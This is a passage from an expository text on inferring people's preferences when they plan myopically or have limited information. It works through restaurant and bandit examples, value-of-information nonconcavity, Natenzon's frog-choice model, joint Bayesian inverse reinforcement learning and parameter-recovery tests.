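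An optimal agent walks east, looks, and eats at the better restaurant, for a total of 4.7, compared with 2.8 at A. An update-myopic agent with a bound of 1 or 2 expects to have to guess between D and E when she arrives, so she values that trip at 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 and goes to A. If she starts one step from D and E, the next observation is within her bound, so she walks over, sees which restaurant is busy, and eats there.

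An observer who knew her beliefs and assumed she planned optimally could try to infer *G*, the value she places on the better restaurant. Going to A from the crossroads implies *G* − 0.3 < 2.8, so *G* is below 3.1. Choosing the better restaurant when it is one step away and A is four steps away implies *G* − 0.1 > 2.6, so *G* is above 2.7. The observer would conclude that the restaurant is about as good as A, and underestimate its value by roughly 2. If a restaurant worth 4 then opened next door to D and E, and she still chose the better of D and E from the same starting point, *G* would have to be above 4, and no single value would fit all her choices.

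The observer could keep *G* at 5 and conclude instead that she hates walking. An optimal agent would go to A from the crossroads if each step lowered her utility by more than 2. But then the walk to A would lower it by more than 4 for a meal worth 3, and she would do better to stay where she was, unless she had to eat.

A reward-myopic agent with C_g = 2 also goes to A from the crossroads, because D and E are beyond her planning bound. If both agents were told which restaurant is the good one, the update-myopic agent would walk the three steps and eat there, because she would no longer need to learn anything, but the reward-myopic agent would still go to A.

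The problem arises in many plans that begin with going somewhere better for learning. The textbook's example is walking to a busy street and then looking for the busiest restaurant there. If the walk takes longer than the bound, an update-myopic visitor sees no benefit in going.

### Signals that are useful only together

An agent can also stop gathering information too soon when she could learn something immediately. Suppose a risky option pays 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, while a safe option pays 0.65. Before choosing, the agent can buy signals about the risky option. Each signal is good or bad news and is correct 60% of the time, independently of the others.

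After one good signal, the probability that the risky option pays is 0.60. This is still below 0.65, so she takes the safe option whether the signal is good or bad, and the signal is worth nothing to her. After two good signals the probability is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

and the risky option becomes the better choice. She gets two good signals with probability 0.26 and then gains about 0.042, so two signals together are worth 0.011 before costs.

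| Signals | Expected gain before costs | Added by the last signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.006 |

Knowing for certain whether the risky option pays would be worth 0.175.

If she can stop after a bad first signal, the plan to buy two requires 1.5 signals on average. The plan is worthwhile if a signal costs less than about 0.007, and longer plans justify a somewhat higher price. An agent with C_m = 1 never buys a signal at any price. On every occasion, she assumes that no other signals will follow the first and correctly concludes that the first alone cannot change her choice.

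After one free good signal, she believes that the risky option pays with probability 0.60. A second good signal would now change her choice, so she will pay up to 0.022 for another signal. An observer might therefore see her refuse a first signal at a price of 0.005 and then, after the free one, buy another at 0.02. An optimal agent who could buy as many signals as she liked at the going price would refuse the first offer only if the risky prize were worth less than about 0.87 to her, and would accept the later one only if it were worth more than about 0.98. To an observer who assumed she was optimal, she would seem to value the prize more than before, though only her beliefs have changed.

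In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein study a related mistake, in which people who already have two weak positive signals of a rare event don't realise that the signals add up to strong evidence. An update-myopic agent fails to foresee having both signals, but she would combine them correctly if she had them.

### Why the first piece of information may be worth nothing

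The value of information is concave if each additional amount of information adds no more value than the one before it. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, it is not concave. An agent with no information already has a favourite option, and a very small amount of information rarely gives her reason to abandon it. The value of information therefore starts out flat and must rise more steeply later if information is ever to be worth anything. In the example above, a single signal is worthless until its accuracy reaches 65%, after which each further percentage point adds 0.005 to its value.

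Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, point out that the original result assumes a finite number of possible states and signals, which rules out most models of how much information to acquire. They give conditions under which the result holds more generally. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that the shape also depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure makes the value concave everywhere, and another almost never does. Changing the measure doesn't help an agent who has to buy signals one at a time, because she pays per signal and so has to measure information by the number of signals.

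Designers of diagnostic programs faced the same difficulty. A program that recommends medical tests should in principle consider every sequence of tests, but this is usually too much to compute, so designers commonly had it assume that only one more test would follow. In 1993, David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Blackford Middleton proposed that programs instead estimate the value of a whole set of tests, using the statistical regularities of large samples. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a more recent method, which estimates the value of information as a point between its value when looking only one step ahead and the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. In the two-signal example these are 0 and 0.175, so any estimate between them would be positive and give the agent a reason to consider gathering information.

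Increasing returns also affect how an agent should divide her attention. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study an agent with a fixed budget of measurements who wants to find the best alternative. When many alternatives are identical as far as she knows, she often does better by ignoring some of them than by measuring all of them equally.

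To see why, suppose the agent has ten free signals like those in the previous example and ten independent risky options of the same kind. Using one signal on each option is worthless, since no option can rise above 0.60. Using two signals on each of five options is worth about 0.033, and using all ten on a single option is worth about 0.057. She would therefore be using her signals well if she examined only one option, though an observer might suspect her of prejudice or laziness.

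### Bandits and the knowledge gradient

Looking one observation ahead still works well often enough that engineers use it on purpose. The knowledge gradient of an option is the expected improvement in the agent's best choice from observing that option once:

$$\nu_x = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i' \,\big|\, \text{observe } x\big] - \max_i \mu_i$$

Here μᵢ is the expected value of option *i* now, and μ′ᵢ is its expected value after the observation. Under the knowledge-gradient rule, an agent who only wants to choose well at the end observes the option with the highest ν. An award citation on the web page *The Knowledge Gradient* credits a 2009 paper by Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik with introducing the method for problems where each measurement may be expensive and noisy.

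In a bandit problem the agent also receives the payoffs along the way. With *T* pulls left, an update-myopic agent with C_m = 1 chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\mu_x + (T-1)\,\nu_x$$

For the diner with ten dinners left, restaurant D has an expected value of 2.5 and a knowledge gradient of 1, which gives it a score of 11.5. Restaurant A has a value of 3 and she has nothing left to learn about it, so its score is 3. She correctly chooses D because its score is higher.

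According to the textbook, update-myopic planning is optimal in some special bandit problems and performs well in bandits generally. In its simulations of two-arm problems with five pulls each, an update-myopic agent and an optimal agent earned similar amounts, although a modest difference could easily have been missed with only ten repetitions. The update-myopic agent's computing time also grew more slowly with the number of pulls. Bandits suit this agent because it can learn about any arm by pulling it, without first having to move somewhere else.

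Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove a bound on the rule's performance for problems with a form of diminishing returns, in which an observation adds less the more the agent has already seen. The flat hunter's problem has this property, but the two-signal problem does not, because its second signal is worth more than its first.

The same defect can appear in a bandit problem. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.53, and the other gives a reward of 1 with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. The uncertain arm's expected reward per pull is 0.50 at first, 0.52 after one success and about 0.54 after two. A single pull can't raise it above 0.53, so an agent with C_m = 1 never tries the uncertain arm, however many pulls remain. With 1,000 pulls left, she could use 100 to test it, which would lose her 3 in expectation but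 gain her about 30 over the remaining 900. An observer who assumed she planned optimally would infer from her refusal that the safe arm was worth nearly 0.6 to her.

Economists have applied similar reasoning to human attention. In the directed-cognition model, people treat each round of search as if it were their last.

### How scarce information makes preferences seem to reverse

All these agents correctly judge how reliable their information is, but go wrong in deciding how much to collect. But even an agent who uses her information perfectly can appear inconsistent if she has little of it. Natenzon (2019) uses this in *Random Choice and Learning* to explain context effects, in which a third option changes how people choose between the other two.

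Suppose a car buyer is choosing between a cheap car and a more expensive, more efficient one, and leans towards the cheap one. The seller then shows her a third car, which is also efficient but costs far more than the other two. She doesn't want it, but after seeing it she prefers the first efficient car to the cheap one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and it is one of three context effects that Ronayne and Brown set out to explain in *Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling*. The other two are the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle choice, and the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles.

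Adding noise to utilities cannot produce the attraction effect. In a random utility model, such as softmax choice, each option has a fixed utility plus a random error, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. Whenever option A has a higher total than both B and C, it also has a higher total than B alone, so adding C can never make the agent more likely to choose A.

Natenzon instead assumes that the agent sees the options imperfectly and knows it. She treats the options as random draws from the same population, receives a noisy signal about each one, and chooses the option with the highest expected value given all the signals. Similar options are easier to compare because the errors in their signals tend to go in the same direction and cancel out in the comparison.

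An extreme case shows how a third option can matter. The agent knows nothing about A, B and C, so each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6. She then learns that A is better than C, and nothing else. Three rankings remain, and A comes first in two of them:

- B, A, C
- A, B, C
- A, C, B

A is now the best option with probability 2/3. Without C, she would have had no reason to favour A over B. Natenzon points out that the reasoning resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant should switch doors after the host opens one.

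The full model, which Natenzon calls the Bayesian probit, gives each option a utility μ and each pair of options a similarity σ between 0 and 1. A single number *p* stands for the precision of the agent's information. When there are only two options, she chooses *i* over *j* with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{2}}\;\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{1-\sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

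where Φ converts a score into a probability, using the normal distribution. Mistakes are rarer when the utilities are further apart, when the options are more similar, and when the information is better.

### What the frogs chose

Natenzon's main example comes from an experiment by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan (2015) with female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. When the frogs heard calls A and B, 63% chose B. When the researchers added a less attractive call C, 55% chose A, 28% chose B and 17% chose C. When the frogs could hear C but not choose it, 61% chose A over B. Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs chose irrationally.

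The choices between pairs already contradict softmax. The frogs chose B over A 63% of the time and A over C 84% of the time, so softmax requires them to choose B over C even more often, about 90% of the time. They did so only 69% of the time. Natenzon's formula allows this if A and C are easy to compare and B and C are not. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a wider class of models in which choice depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the options. It shows that these models have a single testable implication. If an agent usually chooses B over A and A over C, she must choose B over C at a higher rate than the lower of those two rates. The frogs' choices satisfy this condition, since 69% is more than 63%.

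In *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, Natenzon (2016) estimates that B has the highest utility for the frogs and C the lowest, and that A and C are very similar to each other. With these estimates, one stable ranking accounts for both reversals. The model fits the data better than any random utility model, but it has seven parameters and the data contain only six independent percentages, so a close fit is not very impressive. It still scores better on a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

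The better evidence is a prediction Natenzon made after estimating the model without the trials in which C was out of reach. The model predicted that 61% of the frogs would choose A in those trials, which matches the data, whereas the best random utility model predicted 42%. This is only one prediction about one experiment, though it gets the direction of the reversal right.

More information should make the reversal disappear. The table applies Natenzon's rounded estimates to frogs with different amounts of information. Precision is scaled so that the value estimated from the experiment equals 1.

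| Precision of information | Choose B over A, without C | Choose B over A, with C out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 71% | 51% |
| 10 | 84% | 78% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% |

With no information, the frogs choose at random and C makes no difference. A little information helps them compare A with C before they can judge B, which makes them more likely to choose A. As they learn more about B, they choose it for its higher utility, whether or not C is present.

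The model takes the amount of information as given, so it cannot show whether the frogs stopped listening too soon. Natenzon notes that a frog risks meeting a predator or losing a mate while it samples, so a short search may be the right one.

Liu and Trueblood's *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* describes a long-standing rival view that people construct their preferences while choosing, and that context effects should not arise once those preferences are stable. Experience with the options could both inform people and stabilize their preferences, so a decline in context effects with experience fits either explanation.

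Tasks with an objectively correct answer are more useful here, because participants don't have to construct preferences. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) gave people such a task under time pressure and found that the attraction effect appeared in the first seconds, then shrank or disappeared as people revised their choices. The effect persisted only when the options were equally good.

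## Fitting the models, and tests on simulated agents

In the examples so far, the observer knew almost everything about the agent and had to infer only one thing, usually the value of a prize. An observer of real choices rarely knows the agent's beliefs, noise or planning bound, and has to estimate them together with the utilities, which is called joint inference.

Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually say "rewards" where economists say "utilities". According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for studying it. It could help model how humans and animals learn, and it could supply a reward function for an artificial agent. An engineer who only wants the agent to behave well can accept any reward function that achieves this, but someone who wants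 to know what a person values cannot.

### The joint-inference formula

The textbook by Evans and colleagues describes an agent by six parameters:

$$\theta = \langle U, \alpha, b_0, k, \nu, C \rangle$$

*U* is her utility function, α sets the amount of noise in her choices, and *b*₀ is her initial beliefs. *k* is her hyperbolic discount rate, and ν indicates whether she is naive or sophisticated about it. *C* is her planning bound, either C_g or C_m. An agent with *k* = 0 and no bound is the optimal agent, so optimal planning is one of the hypotheses in joint inference.

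The observer records the situation *s*, the agent's observation *o* and her action *a* at every step from 0 to *n*. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each set of parameters in the light of the choices:

$$P(\theta \mid (s,o,a)_{0:n}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=0}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, b_i, U, \alpha, k, \nu, C)$$

*P*(θ) is the prior, the probability that the observer assigned to those parameters before seeing her actions. Each factor in the product is the softmax probability that an agent with those parameters would take the action she took. The observer can multiply these probabilities because the random errors in her choices are independent in the model.

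Here *b*ᵢ is the agent's beliefs at step *i*. The observer computes them by starting from *b*₀ and applying Bayes' rule to everything the agent has seen since. If the observer is wrong about what she saw, the estimate of her utilities can be distorted. The counter *d* from the earlier formulas does not appear because *d* is always 0 for actions she actually takes.

### The steps of a fit and what they cost

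The simplest way to apply the formula is to repeat the food-court calculation from the opening section on a grid of all the parameter combinations the observer considers. For each combination, she solves the planning problem as an agent with those parameters would, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. She then multiplies the probabilities of the actions the real agent took by each other and by the combination's prior probability. Finally, she rescales the results for all the combinations so that they add up to 1.

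To estimate one parameter, the observer adds up the probabilities over all values of the others. The usual summary is the posterior mean, the average of the parameter's possible values weighted by their probabilities.

Most of the computing time goes into solving the planning problems. A grid with 21 possible utilities and six planning bounds contains 126 agents. Adding five noise levels and five discount rates increases this to 3,150, and adding ten possible beliefs increases it to 31,500. Some agents' planning problems also take more work to solve than others. To tell whether a diner plans two dinners ahead or ten, the observer has to solve the ten-dinner problem, even if the diner plans only two ahead.

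Evans and colleagues (2016) kept the computation manageable by using small problems and a coarse grid, and by storing intermediate results for reuse. A grid also contains only the hypotheses that the observer thought of. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from a few demonstrations, replaces the fixed list of goals with open-ended computer programs that describe what the demonstrator is trying to do. The method evaluates each program with a planner that is limited in its choice of both steps and movements.

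### One choice of chocolate

The choice between chocolate, worth *c*, and a 0.3 chance of champagne, worth 20, is small enough to fit by hand. In the textbook's version, the observer knows all of this except *c*. Her prior for *c* gives equal probability to 25 and each whole number from 0 to 19, so its mean is 10.2. She also assumes that the agent doesn't discount and makes practically no random errors (α = 1,000). She then sees the agent choose chocolate once.

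The textbook plots the estimates without giving their values, so the figures here are hand calculations from its priors. An observer who assumes optimal planning can use the exploration threshold from the section on short planning to rule out low values for chocolate. With two pulls left, an optimal agent picks chocolate only if it is worth more than 9.2. The remaining possible values are 25 and those from 10 to 19, which together average 15.5. With ten pulls left, chocolate must be worth more than 16.2, and the four remaining values average 19.8.

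Another observer allows for a planning bound. Her prior is 40% on C_g = 1, 20% on C_g = 2, and 10% each on C_g = 3, 4, 6 and 10. The table shows her inference with ten pulls left, when an agent with C_g = 10 is optimal.

| C_g | Prior probability | Values of chocolate that fit | Their average | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6 to 19, 25 | 13.6 | 54% |
| 2 | 20% | 10 to 19, 25 | 15.5 | 21% |
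| 3 | 10% | 12 to 19, 25 | 16.6 | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 13 to 19, 25 | 17.1 | 7% |
| 6 | 10% | 15 to 19, 25 | 18.3 | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 17 to 19, 25 | 19.8 | 4% |

An agent with C_g = 1 who values chocolate at exactly 6 is indifferent and picks it half the time, so that value gets half weight. Averaging over all the rows gives an estimate of 15.0 for chocolate. The same calculation with two pulls left gives 14.6. The longer horizon raises this observer's estimate by only 0.4, compared with 4.3 for the observer who assumes optimality. When the agent passes up a longer opportunity to explore, an observer who allows for myopia mostly attributes this to short-sightedness. The mean of C_g falls from 3.1 in the prior to 2.9 with two pulls left and to 2.2 with ten.

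The choice is also some evidence about which observer has the better model. With ten pulls left, the observer who assumes optimality gave chocolate a probability of 19% in advance, and the one who allows for a bound gave it 51%. If both models were equally plausible beforehand, the model that allows for a bound is now 2.7 times as probable as the other. With two pulls left, the predictions are 52% and 59%, so the choice hardly distinguishes between the models.

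One choice is very little data, so the observer's estimate depends heavily on her prior. If she had given the six bounds equal probability, her estimate with ten pulls left would have been 16.0. Her conclusion also depends on knowing that the agent gave champagne a probability of 0.3, since an agent who thought champagne very unlikely would pick chocolate no matter how far ahead she planned.

### Why the error has no upper limit

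The difference between 15.0 and 19.8 is modest, but other versions of the same problem make it as large as one likes. Suppose the unknown prize is worth *V* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and *T* pulls remain. An optimal agent prefers chocolate only if

$$c > \frac{pVT}{pT + 1 - p}$$

As *T* grows, the right-hand side approaches *V*. An agent with C_g = 1 prefers chocolate whenever *c* is above *pV*, however many pulls remain. So when an observer who assumes optimality concludes that *c* is close to *V* or higher, its true value may be only just above *pV*.

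For example, suppose the unknown prize has a 1% chance of being worth 600, and chocolate is worth 7. An agent with C_g = 1 compares 7 with 6 and takes the chocolate. If 10,000 pulls remain, the observer concludes that chocolate is worth at least 594. Making the prize ten times as valuable and a tenth as likely leaves the agent's comparison unchanged but, with a long enough horizon, makes the observer's error about ten times as large.

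Evans and his co-authors made the general claim in a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, summarises the paper for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the research. The paper covered two kinds of myopic agent, as well as agents who plan by simulating a sample of possible futures and agents who procrastinate because their time preferences are inconsistent. It described simple everyday situations in which these agents behave differently from an optimal agent. An observer who assumes optimality there makes mistakes that can become arbitrarily bad. In a talk, Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, added that an observer can recover the true preferences by changing the model of the agent.

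The chocolate problem is enough to establish the claim about errors, since that claim needs only one example. Recovering the agent's preferences is harder. If the agent values chocolate at 8 and has C_g = 1, the observer who allows for a bound still estimates the value at 15.0 from one choice with ten pulls left. Her model includes the true value and bound, but she needs to see choices that distinguish them from the alternatives.

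The error also depends on what else the observer considers possible. In the textbook's fit, it can't exceed 25, the top of the prior. If the observer is unsure of α, she can treat the choice of chocolate as an accident, because even an agent choosing at random would pick it half the time.

### When noise absorbs the error

The textbook has another example in which the observer does estimate the noise. Someone has ten days to finish a task. The work has a utility of −1, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward at the end. The person does the work on the last possible day. The observer has to infer the reward, α and, if her model includes naive hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate.

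With two days left, an observer who assumes optimal planning is almost certain that the person doesn't care enough about the task to do it, and gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005. An observer who allows for discounting gives it about 0.2. The second probability is no higher because that observer still considers it possible that the person plans optimally but doesn't care, or discounts and is too impatient to do the work even at the end.

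When the person then does the work, the observer who assumes optimality has to conclude instead that the reward is well above the cost and that his choices are extremely noisy, since he passed up a good option day after day. The other observer also raises her estimate of the reward, but hardly changes her estimate of the noise. The two observers may end up with fairly similar estimates of what the person wants, but the one who assumes optimality now expects him to behave erratically in other tasks too.

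Short planning would not explain this record, because a reward-myopic agent, apart from random errors, does this task on the first day or not at all. If C_g = 1, the agent considers the effort of the work but never the reward, so it never starts. With a higher bound, it recognizes that working today is better than working tomorrow, so it starts at once if the task is worth doing.

### Comparing the model with human judges

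The 2016 paper by Evans and colleagues tested joint inference with human participants. The unknowns in its model are the agent's utilities, beliefs, noise and discount rate, and whether she discounts naively, sophisticatedly or not at all. The model doesn't limit how far ahead she plans, so the experiments tested temptation and false beliefs, not short-sighted planning. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be especially tempting when the agent is close to it.

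In the first experiment, described in the opening section, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's route past the donut shop and Beth's route around it. From Alice's route, the model infers that she is either very noisy or a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donuts on the way.

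In the second experiment, the researchers told people nothing about the walkers' tastes or knowledge and asked them to explain the routes in their own words. Alice's route was explained by 31 people and Beth's by 40. In this version a noodle shop near Beth's route was closed, so she might have been heading there without knowing it was closed. Most explanations involved temptation, false belief or simple preference, and the model also ranked these three highest. Both people and the model favoured false beliefs and preferences over temptation. The model does so because temptation produces the observed routes only within a narrow range of utilities, while the other explanations work over a wider range.

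The third experiment is the most relevant to inconsistent choices. Fifty people saw the same walker on three occasions. She ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, and on the café trip she took the route Beth used to avoid temptation. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The reported margin of error was seven percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. But a model without inconsistent time preferences infers that she prefers donuts, because she chose them more often. About half the participants did not draw that conclusion.

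These experiments compare the model with human opinions, which can't be checked because Alice and Beth are fictional characters with no true preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard of comparison is a priority for further work.

### Fitting planning depth to people's behaviour

One alternative is to test how well a fitted model predicts choices it was not fitted to. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this with two computer games in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. A grid is useless here because 113 numbers describe each moment of the crossing game.

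They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces behaviour, and a discriminator learns to tell it apart from the participants' behaviour. The discriminator's scores for different actions serve as the estimated reward, which the generator learns to maximize. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future.

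Kim and colleagues replaced the single generator with several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead. In the crossing game these distances are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the driving game they run from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another network, the router, gives each planner a weight that depends on the situation *s*. If π_h(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the planner with depth *h* takes action *a*, and *p*(*h*|*s*) is its weight, the predicted behaviour is

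$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s)$$

Each planner, unlike a reward-myopic agent, uses a learned estimate of what lies beyond the last step it plans. A hiker like this might plan only the next stretch of path but still have a rough idea of how good it would be to reach the summit.

The researchers kept 8 of 40 street layouts and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios out of the training data. They tested the model on these by counting how often the participant took the action with the highest predicted probability.

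| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting planning depth vary from moment to moment improved the predictions in both games. The most informative comparison is with the version whose weights are fixed within an episode, because that version uses the same planners and differs only in the router. The benefit of a short horizon on its own is less clear. In the driving game, the standard method without one of its usual terms reached 64.4%, and a single planning depth added only about one percentage point.

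Direct imitation, which learns which action people take in each situation without estimating any reward, made the best predictions. In the driving game, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model correctly estimates what people want or how far ahead they plan.

Accounting for limited planning depth hardly changed the estimated reward. The rewards estimated with and without limited depth had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game. Repeating the same method from a different random starting point gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing game and 0.83 to 0.88 in the driving game. Assuming optimal planning therefore did little harm here, although it can be disastrous in the chocolate problem. This is probably because the chocolate agent gives up a benefit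 that arrives long after her planning bound, while a pedestrian who steps in front of a car faces the consequences within seconds.

Kim and colleagues found that a short horizon is enough for prediction, as did earlier work they cite. In that work, on Google Maps, a model that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon. Kim and colleagues' own method needs a lot of computing time, since training four planners took over four times as much as training one.

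### Parameter recovery

Researchers can check a model's estimates on simulated agents because they know the agents' true parameters, which they don't know for real people. In a parameter-recovery test, they choose an agent's parameters, simulate its choices, fit the model to those choices and compare the estimates with the parameters they chose. If the estimates are wrong even on data the model generated, there is little reason to trust its estimates for real people.

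The chocolate problem gives a small example, again worked out by hand. Suppose many agents each make one choice with ten pulls left. An observer who assumes the agents plan optimally estimates *c* at 19.8 when an agent chooses chocolate and at 8.0 when it chooses the unknown arm. An observer who allows for a planning bound estimates 15.0 and 5.3. The table gives each observer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for two populations. In the first, utilities and planning bounds follow the priors used above. In the second, every agent plans optimally.

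| Observer | Typical error, mixed planning bounds | Typical error, all agents optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Allows for a planning bound | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Ignores the choice and guesses 10.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Allowing for myopia reduces the error by about a quarter when many agents are myopic, but raises it by about a fifth when none are, because the observer wrongly attributes part of their behaviour to short planning. With so little data, an extra parameter helps only if the people under study differ in the trait it describes. Even the smallest error in the table is large for a quantity that nearly always lies between 0 and 19.

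Kim and colleagues tested whether they could recover how much each participant's planning depth changed near a vehicle. They simulated as many episodes as each participant had played, refitted the router to the simulated data, and compared the new ranking of participants with the original. The rank correlation was 0.90 in the crossing game. However, they kept the planners fixed, so the test covers only the router, not the joint estimation of reward and depth.

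Retraining the whole system was a harder test, at least in the driving game. Participants' estimated changes in depth had an average correlation of only 0.20 between training runs in that game, compared with 0.75 in the crossing game. The same driving behaviour could therefore seem to show a participant looking further ahead near other cars after one training run but not after the next.

People whose inferred depth varied more between situations had lower scores on an anxiety questionnaire (correlation −0.30). The recovery test also showed that this correlation could arise purely from differences in which depths people used overall, with no difference in how they adapted to the situation. The correlation disappeared when the researchers fitted the router for a shorter time.

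### When a bias leaves no trace in behaviour

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, ran larger recovery tests on a different limit, attention. Their simulated agent simplifies a scene by leaving out some objects and plans optimally for the rest. It weighs the benefit of noticing an object against the effort, but it is also biased towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. The observer knows what the agent wants and tries to infer these biases.

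They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver had a random bias for each kind of object and produced 125 trips. The fit recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars much less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100, compared with 10 for a cone, so the benefit of noticing parked cars outweighs most biases and drivers with very different biases behave alike.

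The same difficulty affects planning bounds. With two pulls left, every agent with C_g of 2 or more makes the same choice between chocolate and champagne, so no amount of such data can distinguish a bound of 2 from a bound of 10. Measuring a planning bound requires problems in which different bounds lead to different choices. Even then, different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* studies this problem for agents whose discounting is not exponential.

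Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an observer who is wrong about an agent's limits can still explain her behavior by adjusting her rewards. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tends to overlook ice, then fitted a model of a driver who notices everything. The model could include a preference for ice between cones, random errors and a discount rate, but it still fitted badly. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, whereas the fitted one crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal. None of the rewards they tried could reproduce the effect of limited attention, just as no value of the reward could explain why the agent in the earlier project example refused the project and later finished it.

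To apply the method to realistic traffic, Banerjee and colleagues took ten scenes from recordings by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. The other vehicles moved as they had in the recordings. Planning afresh for every possible pattern of attention would have taken far too long, so they used a driving program they had already trained and hid vehicles from it to imitate a driver who had not noticed them. The fit recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving, which was the least the method needed to settle on an answer. They leave estimating rewards and biases together, and testing the method on people, for future work.

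### Agents who stop searching or are still learning

Models can also be fitted to an agent's decision to stop gathering information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows how an observer can estimate both an agent's utility and her cost of making observations. Its examples include searching for an object and detecting a change as quickly as possible. The method assumes that the agent is rational given this cost, so if she stops because of a bound like C_m, the observer will tend to overestimate the cost. The same ambiguity arises with the flat hunter who settles for less.

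Most of these fits also assume that the agent's way of planning stays the same throughout the observations. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* and consider someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. In one version, her average loss compared with good choices shrinks towards zero over time. In the other, her behaviour gradually approaches softmax choice with the correct values. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her preferences, and prove that no guarantee is possible for others. The observer should give her later choices more weight than her early ones, because she may at first choose things she does not want.

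## How inferred utilities change as choices repeat

An observer with the right model of an agent usually learns more about its utilities from a hundred choices than from one, but with the wrong model, more choices can make her more certain of a false answer. Some repeated choices add no information, whatever model she uses.

### Ten refusals in a row

Suppose the agent in the chocolate problem has ten pulls and takes chocolate, worth *c* to her, every time. She learns nothing about the other arm, so her beliefs stay the same and only the number of pulls left changes.

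An optimal agent explores only if the value of chocolate, *c*, is below a threshold that falls as the pulls run out, from 16.2 with ten left to 13.6 with five and 6 with one. If she makes almost no errors, her first refusal to explore shows that *c* is above 16.2, and the other nine refusals follow from that. An observer who assumes optimal planning therefore estimates *c* at 19.8 after both one refusal and ten.

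The observer who allows for a planning bound learns almost as little from the repeated choices, raising the estimate only from 15.0 to 15.2. A reward-myopic agent's threshold stays level until fewer pulls remain than her bound C_g, and then it falls too, so she also has no reason to start exploring later. The estimate rises slightly because the observer can rule out an exactly indifferent agent, who would rarely pick chocolate ten times in a row.

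Noise changes this, because each refusal to explore then counts as separate evidence. Suppose the agent values chocolate at 12, plans one pull at a time and has α = 0.5. An observer knows α, assumes optimal planning, and thinks chocolate's utility *c* is equally likely to be 12 or 18. In her model, an agent with *c* = 12 should explore at once, and delaying by one pull lowers its expected utility by 0.3 × (20 − 12) = 2.4. If that agent expects to choose well afterwards, it takes chocolate on the first pull with probability 23%, compared with 96% for an agent with *c* = 18.

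| Refusals seen | Probability that *c* is 18 | Estimate of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 81% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 95% | 17.7 |
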